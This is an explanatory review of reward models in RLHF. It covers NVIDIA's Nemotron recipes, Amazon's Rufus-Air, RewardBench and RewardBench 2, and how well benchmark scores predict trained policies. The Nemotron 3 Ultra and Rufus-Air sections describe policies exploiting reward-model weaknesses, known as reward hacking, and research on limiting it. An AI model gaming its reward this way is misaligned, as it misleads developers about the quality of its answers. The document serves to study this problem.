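| D | 3,000 | 4.5 | −0.25 | 4.25 |

Response B has a weight of 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8. That is 0.3 above the average weight of 0.5, and B's adjustment is half of that difference, or 0.15. B and D began with equal rewards, but B now leads because it reached the same quality with less reasoning. A comes last even though it is the shortest.

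The response with the shortest reasoning also gets a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. A doesn't qualify. NVIDIA then repeats both calculations for the length of the final answer.

A prompt is not penalised for needing long reasoning, since all the responses to it will be long. The adjustments for the shortest and longest reasoning always differ by 0.5, whether the lengths differ by 2,000 tokens or by 20. The pressure towards brevity continues even after the responses have become short, when only the judge's scores counteract it.

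NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training "without sacrificing accuracy". It gives no separate figures for the reasoning and the final answers, so it is unclear how much of the reduction a user would notice.

### Larger policies and weaker reward models

Nano's judge had more than seven times as many parameters as Nano. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, more than twice as many as that judge. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or weaker. Judges that reason before giving a verdict reduced the problem, but many failures remained.

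NVIDIA reports observing this in its own training but gives no rates or examples, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible because a more capable policy can write a wider range of convincing answers, and RLHF reinforces whichever ones the judge overrates.

In response, NVIDIA built a new judge from the version of Ultra that had completed supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on more data. The new judge also follows written principles. NVIDIA had introduced this feature for a smaller model, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that it let the team guide answers about safety and the model's identity. When Ultra's judge receives several principles, it gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking under each one, then an overall verdict. Only the overall scores count towards the reward. Without principles, the judge assesses general helpfulness.

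NVIDIA used this judge in several rounds of RLHF to train a chat teacher, a version of Ultra that specialises in conversation. After each round, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. Changing a principle changes what the judge rewards without retraining it, so the team could target a newly found weakness in the next round. This can only help with faults that show up on the internal benchmarks.

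### Distilling the chat teacher into Ultra

The chat teacher was one of more than ten specialised teachers, and NVIDIA combined their abilities in a single student model. The student had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on verifiable rewards. To learn from the chat teacher, the student writes an answer to a chat prompt, and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. In the basic version of the method, the advantage of a token is

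$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where s_t is the prompt and the answer up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the advantage is ln 3, about 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −0.69 and the token becomes less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for the whole answer. NVIDIA calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

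NVIDIA ran the process twice. After the first round, it trained a second chat teacher, starting from the newly distilled model. The second round produced the final Ultra.

Distillation can pass on any bad habits the chat teacher learned from its judge, but it limits how much worse they can get. Extra RLHF can push a model further in the direction of a flawed reward, while extra distillation does not, because the advantage shrinks to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

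*Nemotron-Cascade 2* suggests that distillation is also faster than RLHF. From the checkpoint in the earlier table, 52 steps of distillation brought the scores to 85.5 on hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing. After 160 steps, RLHF had reached only 80.7 on hard prompts, with a similar result on creative writing. But one of the teachers was itself trained with RLHF, and the comparison doesn't count the steps used to train it.

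NVIDIA's main results for Ultra cover instruction following and long conversations but include no Arena-Hard score. They do not show how much the chat teacher improved open-ended answers.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a newer version of the recipe. The judge now compares each of the policy's answers with the same fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B-it, rather than with one another, so an answer's reward no longer depends on which other answer it is paired with. The reward is now the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria. NVIDIA also trained the judge to reason more briefly, because slow verdicts delay training.

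The resulting teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. NVIDIA aimed the second stage partly at chat quality, which had improved more slowly than reasoning and tool use.

### Why Rufus-Air leaves the learned reward until last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's team trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and finished with RLHF.

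Chang and colleagues ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. Programs can check mathematics and code fairly reliably, so those stages run early. A learned reward for open-ended answers is much easier to exploit, so the team put it last to limit how long the policy trains on it. Instruction following is an exception, because it comes third among the reinforcement learning stages even though a language model grades it against a rubric. The team argues that the policy already follows instructions fairly well by then, which leaves little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking in that stage.

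The argument about time is weaker than it looks, because a stage of 30 steps applies the same number of updates wherever it comes in the sequence. Putting the stage last prevents later stages from building on any bad behaviors it creates, but also from correcting them before the model reaches users.

Amazon included RLHF in Rufus-Air's training because answers had become longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because none of those stages checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. Amazon hoped that a learned reward would make answers shorter, although such rewards often make them longer.

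### A small reward model and three failed sets of prompts

Chang and colleagues computed the reward with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model from the Skywork family that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs. The model is open, so other teams can repeat the stage without collecting new human labels. It has less than a tenth as many parameters as Rufus-Air, the kind of size mismatch that worried NVIDIA.

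The team considered three public datasets as sources of prompts. They removed empty and otherwise defective examples, then used the Skywork model to score the chosen and rejected answers already in the data.

| Dataset | Examples before and after filtering | Average score, chosen / rejected | Average tokens, chosen / rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 / 53,502 | 17.06 / 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
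| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 / 29,506 | 9.60 / 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 / 75,815 | −4.23 / −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers is widest for HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points, which suggests that the reward model separates good answers from bad ones best on that dataset. This gap is more informative than the scores themselves, because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero. The table is therefore not evidence that Arena's answers are better than HH-RLHF's.

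During training with HelpSteer3's prompts, however, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not consistently score answers to such varied and complex requests. Prompts about following instructions or using tools similarly failed because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. Unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts also caused damage, mainly to coding and instruction following, so the team filtered out the defective examples.

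These failures are described without benchmark figures, so it is hard to judge how bad they were. Still, the HelpSteer3 result is a reason to be cautious about testing reward models on recorded answers. The two answers in each HelpSteer3 pair came from different models and often differed greatly in quality. During RLHF, the reward model has to rank several answers from one policy, which are likely to be much closer in quality.

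HelpSteer3's prompts can be suitable for RLHF, since NVIDIA used them to train Nano with a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring. The recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but plausibly a weaker reward model needs simpler prompts.

The team settled on the 75,815 filtered prompts from HH-RLHF, the oldest and simplest of the three datasets. During training, the policy generated new answers and the Skywork model scored them. The team did not use the dataset's human labels at this stage.

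### Rufus-Air's length penalty and noisy scores

Chang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of an overlong answer, and the penalty rises linearly with length. It applies only if the raw score is positive. Zero is an odd threshold because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so two equally padded answers may be treated differently for reasons unrelated to their quality. In the HH-RLHF data, even the chosen answers have an average score below zero, although Rufus-Air's own answers may well score higher.

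NVIDIA's length control does not have this problem, because it compares responses only within a group and does not depend on the sign of the reward. It needs the length of every response in the group before it can adjust any reward, but GRPO already requires the whole group to finish.

Chang and colleagues also warn that the scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer. They tested one effect of noise in an earlier stage, where a language model graded the policy's answers to web-search questions. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could make a small grading error in that stage count as much as a real success.

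The team trained two versions of the policy that differed only in whether they used this division. Accuracy on held-out questions was higher without it at every matched check, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it. This was a search task, not RLHF, but small differences between a scalar reward model's scores pose the same problem.

### What RLHF added to Rufus-Air

The RLHF stage was short. In each iteration, the policy generated five answers to each of 768 prompts, and Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29. By then, training had used roughly 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set.

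| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Open-ended answers improved by this measure, and the other skills the team monitored barely changed. The small reward model did no visible damage, perhaps because the run was short and the prompts were simple. The result does not contradict NVIDIA's warning about weak reward models.

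The Arena-Hard scores also come from a model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins. Rufus-Air could have gained by exploiting a preference that Claude shares with the Skywork model, perhaps for confident or neatly formatted answers, but not simply by exploiting a quirk peculiar to Skywork, since Claude did not supply the reward. The team used only one judge, and human judgments would be a stronger test.

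During training, the team also tracked rewards on Arena-Hard prompts. Those rewards came from the Skywork model, so they would have risen even if the policy had been exploiting Skywork's flaws.

Rufus-Air remained weak at creative writing, scoring 52.97 in Chang and colleagues' tests, compared with 60.3 for the official GLM-4.5-Air and 61.5 for Nemotron 3 Super. The team had not tried a reward model designed to judge style. Scores from different companies are harder to compare because the companies may use different judges and opponents. Chang and colleagues point out that NVIDIA names neither for some of its published Arena-Hard results.

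### The order of the stages

Nano trained on verifiable rewards immediately after supervised fine-tuning, then with RLHF, then on verifiable rewards again. Other NVIDIA models follow different orders. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), published the same month as Nano's report, describes a model that began reinforcement learning with RLHF.

| Model | Training after supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF, then mathematics and code |
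| Nemotron 3 Nano | Verifiable rewards, RLHF, verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Instruction following and tool use, distillation, RLHF, long documents, code |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Verifiable and learned rewards together, software engineering, RLHF |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mixed tasks with mostly verifiable rewards, then distillation from teachers that include a chat teacher |
| Rufus-Air | Reasoning, code, instruction following, tool use, RLHF |

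In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF reduced repetition and shortened the reasoning on simple questions, which made the later mathematics and coding stages more efficient and stable. It also raised mathematics and code scores, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or code. Nano's reasoning grew longer under RLHF until NVIDIA added length control, so a learned reward can lengthen or shorten reasoning, depending on the policy and the reward model.

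Three months later, NVIDIA moved RLHF to after instruction-following training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* explains that training on checkable instructions can lower Arena-Hard scores, and that RLHF afterwards can restore chat quality with almost no effect on instruction following. This held only when the policy reasoned before answering. When NVIDIA also applied RLHF to answers without reasoning, instruction following fell so far that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

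Nano's final round of verifiable rewards could repair skills that RLHF had weakened, but this evidence suggests it could also remove some of the chat quality that RLHF had just added. Nano's published results do not separate the two effects.

Training on both kinds of reward at once avoids the need to choose an order. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA used the judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside tasks with verifiable rewards, and then ran RLHF again at the end. Training on all the tasks together gave steady gains, whereas training on one at a time caused severe losses in other areas. NVIDIA also mixed RLHF into the training of Ultra's instruction-following teacher to keep it from overfitting to its training tasks. Learned and verifiable rewards can thus each act as a check on the other.

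These recipes don't show which order is best. Chang and colleagues describe their recipe as one that worked, shaped by earlier experiments and a limited budget. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* argues that the right order depends on the model. Comparing its results with those of the first Cascade model doesn't isolate the effect of order, because NVIDIA also changed the training data and tasks.

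## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: what the scores measure and predict

Chang and colleagues had to train on HelpSteer3's prompts to find out that the prompts did not suit their reward model. Such trials take a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues used 16 H100 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours, for each reinforcement learning run on a policy with only 8 billion parameters. Scoring a reward model of that size on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, takes about eight minutes. If the score predicted how good the trained policy would be, developers could compare reward models without training any policies.

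### The first RewardBench

Researchers used to test reward models on held-out comparisons from older preference datasets, but annotators disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) instead uses pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. The benchmark, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

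| Category | Pairs | Typical pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | An answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question and a fluent answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a dangerous answer, or a useful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code and the same code with a bug |

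The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The overall score is an average of the four categories and a fifth one, made up of older test sets, which counts half as much. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the leader in Lambert and colleagues' results, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four categories and 74.3 on the older sets:

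$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

A reward model can get many of the Chat pairs right by choosing the longer answer. According to Ai2's notes on the leaderboard's Hugging Face page, chosen answers in the largest Chat subset average 2,283 characters and rejected ones 646. In the largest Chat Hard subset the averages are 287 and 712, so a reward model that favours long answers does badly there. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% of Chat pairs right but only 31.3% of those in that Chat Hard subset, far below chance. Length may not fully explain the low score, because the rejected answers in that subset are also fluent responses to a closely related question.

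### Crowding at the top

Starling-RM-34B led the ranking in Ai2's *RewardBench* launch post. In the later published results it scored 81.4, more than seven points behind ArmoRM. In July 2025 Liu and colleagues listed several open models with scores between 93 and 95, and their own Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reached 96.4.

Much of this late progress was specific to RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models' scores on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks variously improved, worsened or stayed the same. For example, an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters outscores GPT-4o, used as a judge, by 93.1 to 86.7 on RewardBench but trails it by 64.7 to 73.1 on RM-Bench.

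In *RM-Bench* (2024), the same language models write both the correct and the subtly wrong answers, so a reward model gains little from recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Researchers still use RM-Bench together with JudgeBench, as in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). JudgeBench tests whether a model can spot correct answers to hard problems.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some of that data overlapped with RewardBench prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, describes searching Skywork's 80,000 training pairs for runs of at least seven words that also appear in those prompts. The subset counts add up to 673 matches, including 233 for a mathematics subset with 447 prompts.

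The overlap was apparently accidental, and most of it came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and collects the user questions it generates. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. The search compared only prompts, so it does not show that reward models had also trained on the benchmark's answers. Skywork later released a version of its data without the matching examples.

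Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard and warns on its Hugging Face page that many of the top models trained on contaminated data. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the first RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which agreed closely for reward models the team had trained itself but less closely for other developers' models. This suggests that some developers had optimised for the first RewardBench. Papers still report its scores, including *RightDiff* (November 2026).

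### Building RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. The first RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, but about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in the new one come from previously unreleased WildChat conversations between people and chatbots. The team also checked that the prompts did not appear in 20 widely used evaluations. This protection weakens over time because the prompts and answers are now public.

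Every prompt outside the Ties domain has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct result | Incorrect results |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | Comply with it |
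| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question | Address slightly different questions |
| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers | Any number of bad ones |

For RewardBench 2's Factuality subset, the team collected ordinary answers and answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. An answer labelled accurate could still contain an error that both models missed. Reward models missed ordinary mistakes more often than deliberate ones.

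One item in the precise instruction following domain asks for the root meaning of "politics" and for an emoji at the end of every sentence. A program checks the constraint, and the team confirmed by hand that meeting it had not spoiled the answer. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, the reward model might have to compare an excellent answer that breaks the constraint with a poor one that meets it, and it's unclear which should score higher.

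For Math, several models each wrote five answers to a problem, and the most common result became the reference. The team then checked every item by hand. For Focus, a language model rewrote the user's prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompt served as the wrong answers to the original. The team checked this method on examples but did not verify every item.

The Safety labels are the most debatable. In one item the user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer labelled correct is a refusal. Some users would find that less helpful than a guide with a warning. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid contested cases by leaving out several categories of request. Each item also sets one refusal against three answers that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well. Developers who want to avoid an overcautious assistant also need a test like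 the 250 pairs in the first RewardBench where the refusal was the wrong choice.

### Scoring an item

One Math item gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. All the angles are below 90° and no two are equal, so the right answer is an acute scalene triangle. The three wrong answers all call it obtuse, and two of them claim that 80° is greater than 90°. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

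| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Acute scalene | 2.1 |
| Obtuse, first version | 0.4 |
| Obtuse, second version | 1.3 |
| Obtuse, third version | 2.2 |

The reward model ranks the right answer above two of the three wrong ones, so it would score two out of three on a test made of pairs. It gets no credit on RewardBench 2 because it scored the third wrong answer highest. Random guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2, compared with 50% on pairs.

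This format makes the benchmark harder even if the individual comparisons are no more difficult. A reward model that beat each of the three wrong answers 90% of the time, independently, would get only 73% of the items right (0.9³). Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and the format probably accounts for part of that drop.

Judges can take the same test by rating each answer from 1 to 10. A judge that gives its top rating to both the right answer and one wrong answer scores half a point for the item. A three-way tie scores 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25.

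The Ties domain has a separate scoring rule. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should value them about equally. Malik and colleagues first check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. They then check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

$$r_{\text{lowest right}} - r_{\text{highest wrong}} > r_{\text{highest right}} - r_{\text{lowest right}}$$

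Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and violet at 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2, and the wrong answer brown at 2.9. The model passes the first check because every correct answer scores higher than brown. It fails the second because violet leads brown by only 0.3, less than the 0.8 between red and violet. If brown had scored 1.0, violet would lead by 2.2 and the model would pass both checks. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two.

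The second check matters for RLHF. With the first set of scores, changing the answer from violet to red raises the reward more than changing it from brown to violet. Training would therefore push the policy to say "red" every time and give it a weaker incentive to avoid wrong answers.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Since Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, one Ties prompt affects the final score almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

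### Which reward models lead

The following table shows six of the leading entries in Malik and colleagues' results. "IF" stands for precise instruction following.

| Model | Average | IF | Factuality | Math | Focus | Safety | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
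| PGRM | 80.0 | 50.6 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for all six reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Amazon used to train Rufus-Air, gets only half of those items right. This is consistent with the trouble Amazon had with prompts of that kind. Developers can often work around the weakness by using a program to check whether a response follows such instructions.

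Models with similar averages can differ widely in individual categories. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from Ai2, using either Skywork's 80,000 pairs or the 270,000 pairs that Ai2 had used for its Tulu models. The Skywork version averaged 66.7 and the Tulu version 63.5, but the Skywork version scored much higher on Focus (93.7 to 71.3) and lower on Factuality (62.9 to 74.3). Combining the two datasets gave the best average.

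Math scores on RewardBench 2 depended more on the starting model than on the preference data. A reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, while one built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9. RewardBench 2 therefore partly measures the knowledge that a reward model inherits from its starting model.

The top of the ranking has changed little since 2025. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) compares published systems, and Skywork's 84.1 is the highest score it lists for a trained reward model. A judge that uses rubrics derived from HelpSteer3 reaches 82.3. Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for an experimental Skywork model trained on all 40 million of their pairs, including discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In August 2026, a Stanford measurement database held results for 188 models and listed the benchmark as not saturated.

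Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 items from each remaining domain to develop its method. This leaves only 60 precise instruction-following items in its test set, so each one is worth 1.7 points of that domain's score.

### Doubts about the Skywork scores

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model beats much larger ones on every benchmark, which raises suspicion. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), who led NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer3, tested whether Skywork's models had learned features of a benchmark. Wang used 154 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions from JudgeBench, where the prompts tell the model answering to repeat its chosen letter five times, such as "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. This should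 not affect which answer is correct, because each answer also states its choice once normally.

| Skywork model | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First version, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |

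The experimental model lost about 21 of the 154 pairs and fell behind the version trained on less data. Wang takes this as evidence of overfitting to JudgeBench but does not claim that it proves contamination. The model that leads RewardBench 2 was trained on 26 million pairs, and it dropped no more than the others. The test therefore gives more reason to doubt the 86.5 than the 84.1, though it was small and used a different benchmark.

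Skywork had not released its 26 million pairs, so outsiders could not search them for overlaps as Lambert had searched the earlier dataset. Wang points out that this puts open developers at a disadvantage, because outsiders can check only their data for contamination. Among other remedies, Wang proposes a benchmark whose test items stay private.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

A high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts better answers. Malik and colleagues first tested whether it does using best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for every prompt, and the team graded those answers.

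The average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the average grade (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain, and Math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties predicted less, perhaps because none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills they measure.

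Using Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate the answers affects this result. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers to each prompt were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less. Even the results on the seven evaluations no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 correlation applies to a fairly weak model whose answers vary widely in quality, and it may not hold for a strong assistant.

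The evaluations also provide little evidence about open-ended helpfulness. Six of the seven cover mathematics, code, trivia, reasoning puzzles and checkable instructions, which can be graded with a program or a reference answer. Only AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat, and its grades come from a language model.

### Seventeen reward models in PPO

In the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. They started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT and took the prompts from the Tulu preference data. They then evaluated the resulting policies on nine tasks from Ai2's standard evaluation suite, on which the starting model averages 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation, averages 60.3.

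| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built from a Tulu model, with Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

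RewardBench 2 does identify terrible reward models. The one that scored 6.1, well below chance, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine in the first row, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy averaged 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a policy that averaged 60.2, about the same as the DPO model.

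Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model over a variety of training settings, which may have narrowed these differences. If a run improved and then deteriorated, only its peak counts, so the figures do not show which reward models were easiest to over-optimise. A developer with one set of settings and no reliable way to find the peak could see larger differences.

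The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16. But the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

Calculated from the team's published figures, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's average is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that had reversed labels. The correlation with best-of-16 results also falls without those three, but stays positive at 0.65. The 14 others are closer to the choice a developer actually faces, since no developer would consider a reward model with reversed labels. The −0.72 mostly reflects the mismatched models in this selection and should not be read as a general rule that better scores make worse policies.

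The problem also appears on benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. On the first RewardBench, the three Llama-based models score between 88.6 and 89.3, while the nine models in the table's first row score between 76.2 and 85.9. The Llama-based models also rank first on RM-Bench.

### The effect of model lineage

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model works best in PPO when it comes from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages here differ only slightly, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, which Ai2 and Meta trained further in different ways. Reward models built from a later Tulu checkpoint, taken after reinforcement learning, still worked well and produced policies that scored 59.8 and 59.9.

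Mismatched training prompts lowered scores less than a mismatched starting model did. Two reward models were initialised from Tulu 3 8B SFT but trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, which included fewer prompts like those used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, higher than those trained with the Llama-based reward models but lower than those trained with any fully matched one.

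The Llama-based reward models did best at choosing among 16 of Tulu's answers, so they were not generally bad at judging them. But in best-of-16 all the answers come from the starting policy, while PPO keeps changing the policy. A plausible explanation is that these reward models made more mistakes on the new answers that appeared during training.

Reward models' bias towards answers from their own model family may help explain the difference in PPO. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. Malik and colleagues do not show that this bias causes the difference, and other researchers have found that the spread of a reward model's scores also affects training.

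The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one policy. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap. They did not test reward models whose tokenizers differ from Tulu's, because that is complicated to implement.

The recipes in the previous section show that a reward model doesn't always need to share a lineage with the model it trains. Amazon raised the Arena-Hard scores of Rufus-Air, a GLM model, with a reward model built from Qwen3, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a judge built from a Qwen model. Neither company tried a matched reward model for comparison, so their models may have lost some quality. Both also measured success largely by having a language model judge chat answers, whereas Ai2 averaged scores across nine tasks.

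### Copying the recipe

The RewardBench 2 abstract calls the benchmark "highly correlated with downstream performance", which is accurate for best-of-N sampling with Tulu 3 8B SFT. For PPO, the paper claims only a rough signal at the low end of the scale. Malik and colleagues conclude that RLHF is unlikely to work well with a reward model that scores badly, but that a good score does not ensure that it will. They advise against choosing a reward model for RLHF by its rank, which someone who read only the abstract could easily do. Neither the best-of-N experiment nor the PPO experiment measured which policy's answers people preferred. Another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, checks its scores against that outcome.

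The team's advice depends on how a developer plans to use the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the team considers it reasonable to download a model that scores well in the relevant domains. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, told VentureBeat (*Your AI models are failing in production*) that he also recommends the benchmark for choosing a model to filter training data.

For RLHF, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model with the same preference data and settings as a leading one, but starting from their own policy's model, rather than use the leading model's finished weights. Two of the 17 reward models can be compared directly because the team trained both for one pass over the same combined data at the same learning rate.

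| Starting model for the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 60.4 |

Initialising the reward model from the policy's own model lowered its benchmark score by 4.6 points but raised the policy's score after PPO by 5.9 points. Training a reward model of this size takes 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data, about a twelfth of the compute for one PPO run. Developers are more often limited by data than by compute. Ai2's and Skywork's earlier preference sets are public, but the 26 million pairs used to train the current leader are unreleased, so developers can download its checkpoint but can't reproduce its training.

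## Preference Proxy Evaluations: testing reward models against human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and judged them by the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors instead of by standard tasks. The team, based at the University of California, Berkeley, then looked for measurements of a reward model that would have predicted those votes. It released these measurements as a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in October 2024 and presented the work at ICLR 2025.

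### Nine policies trained on the same answers

The team gathered 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Arena conversations and the rest from a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt, or 128,000 in total, and all nine reward models scored the same answers.

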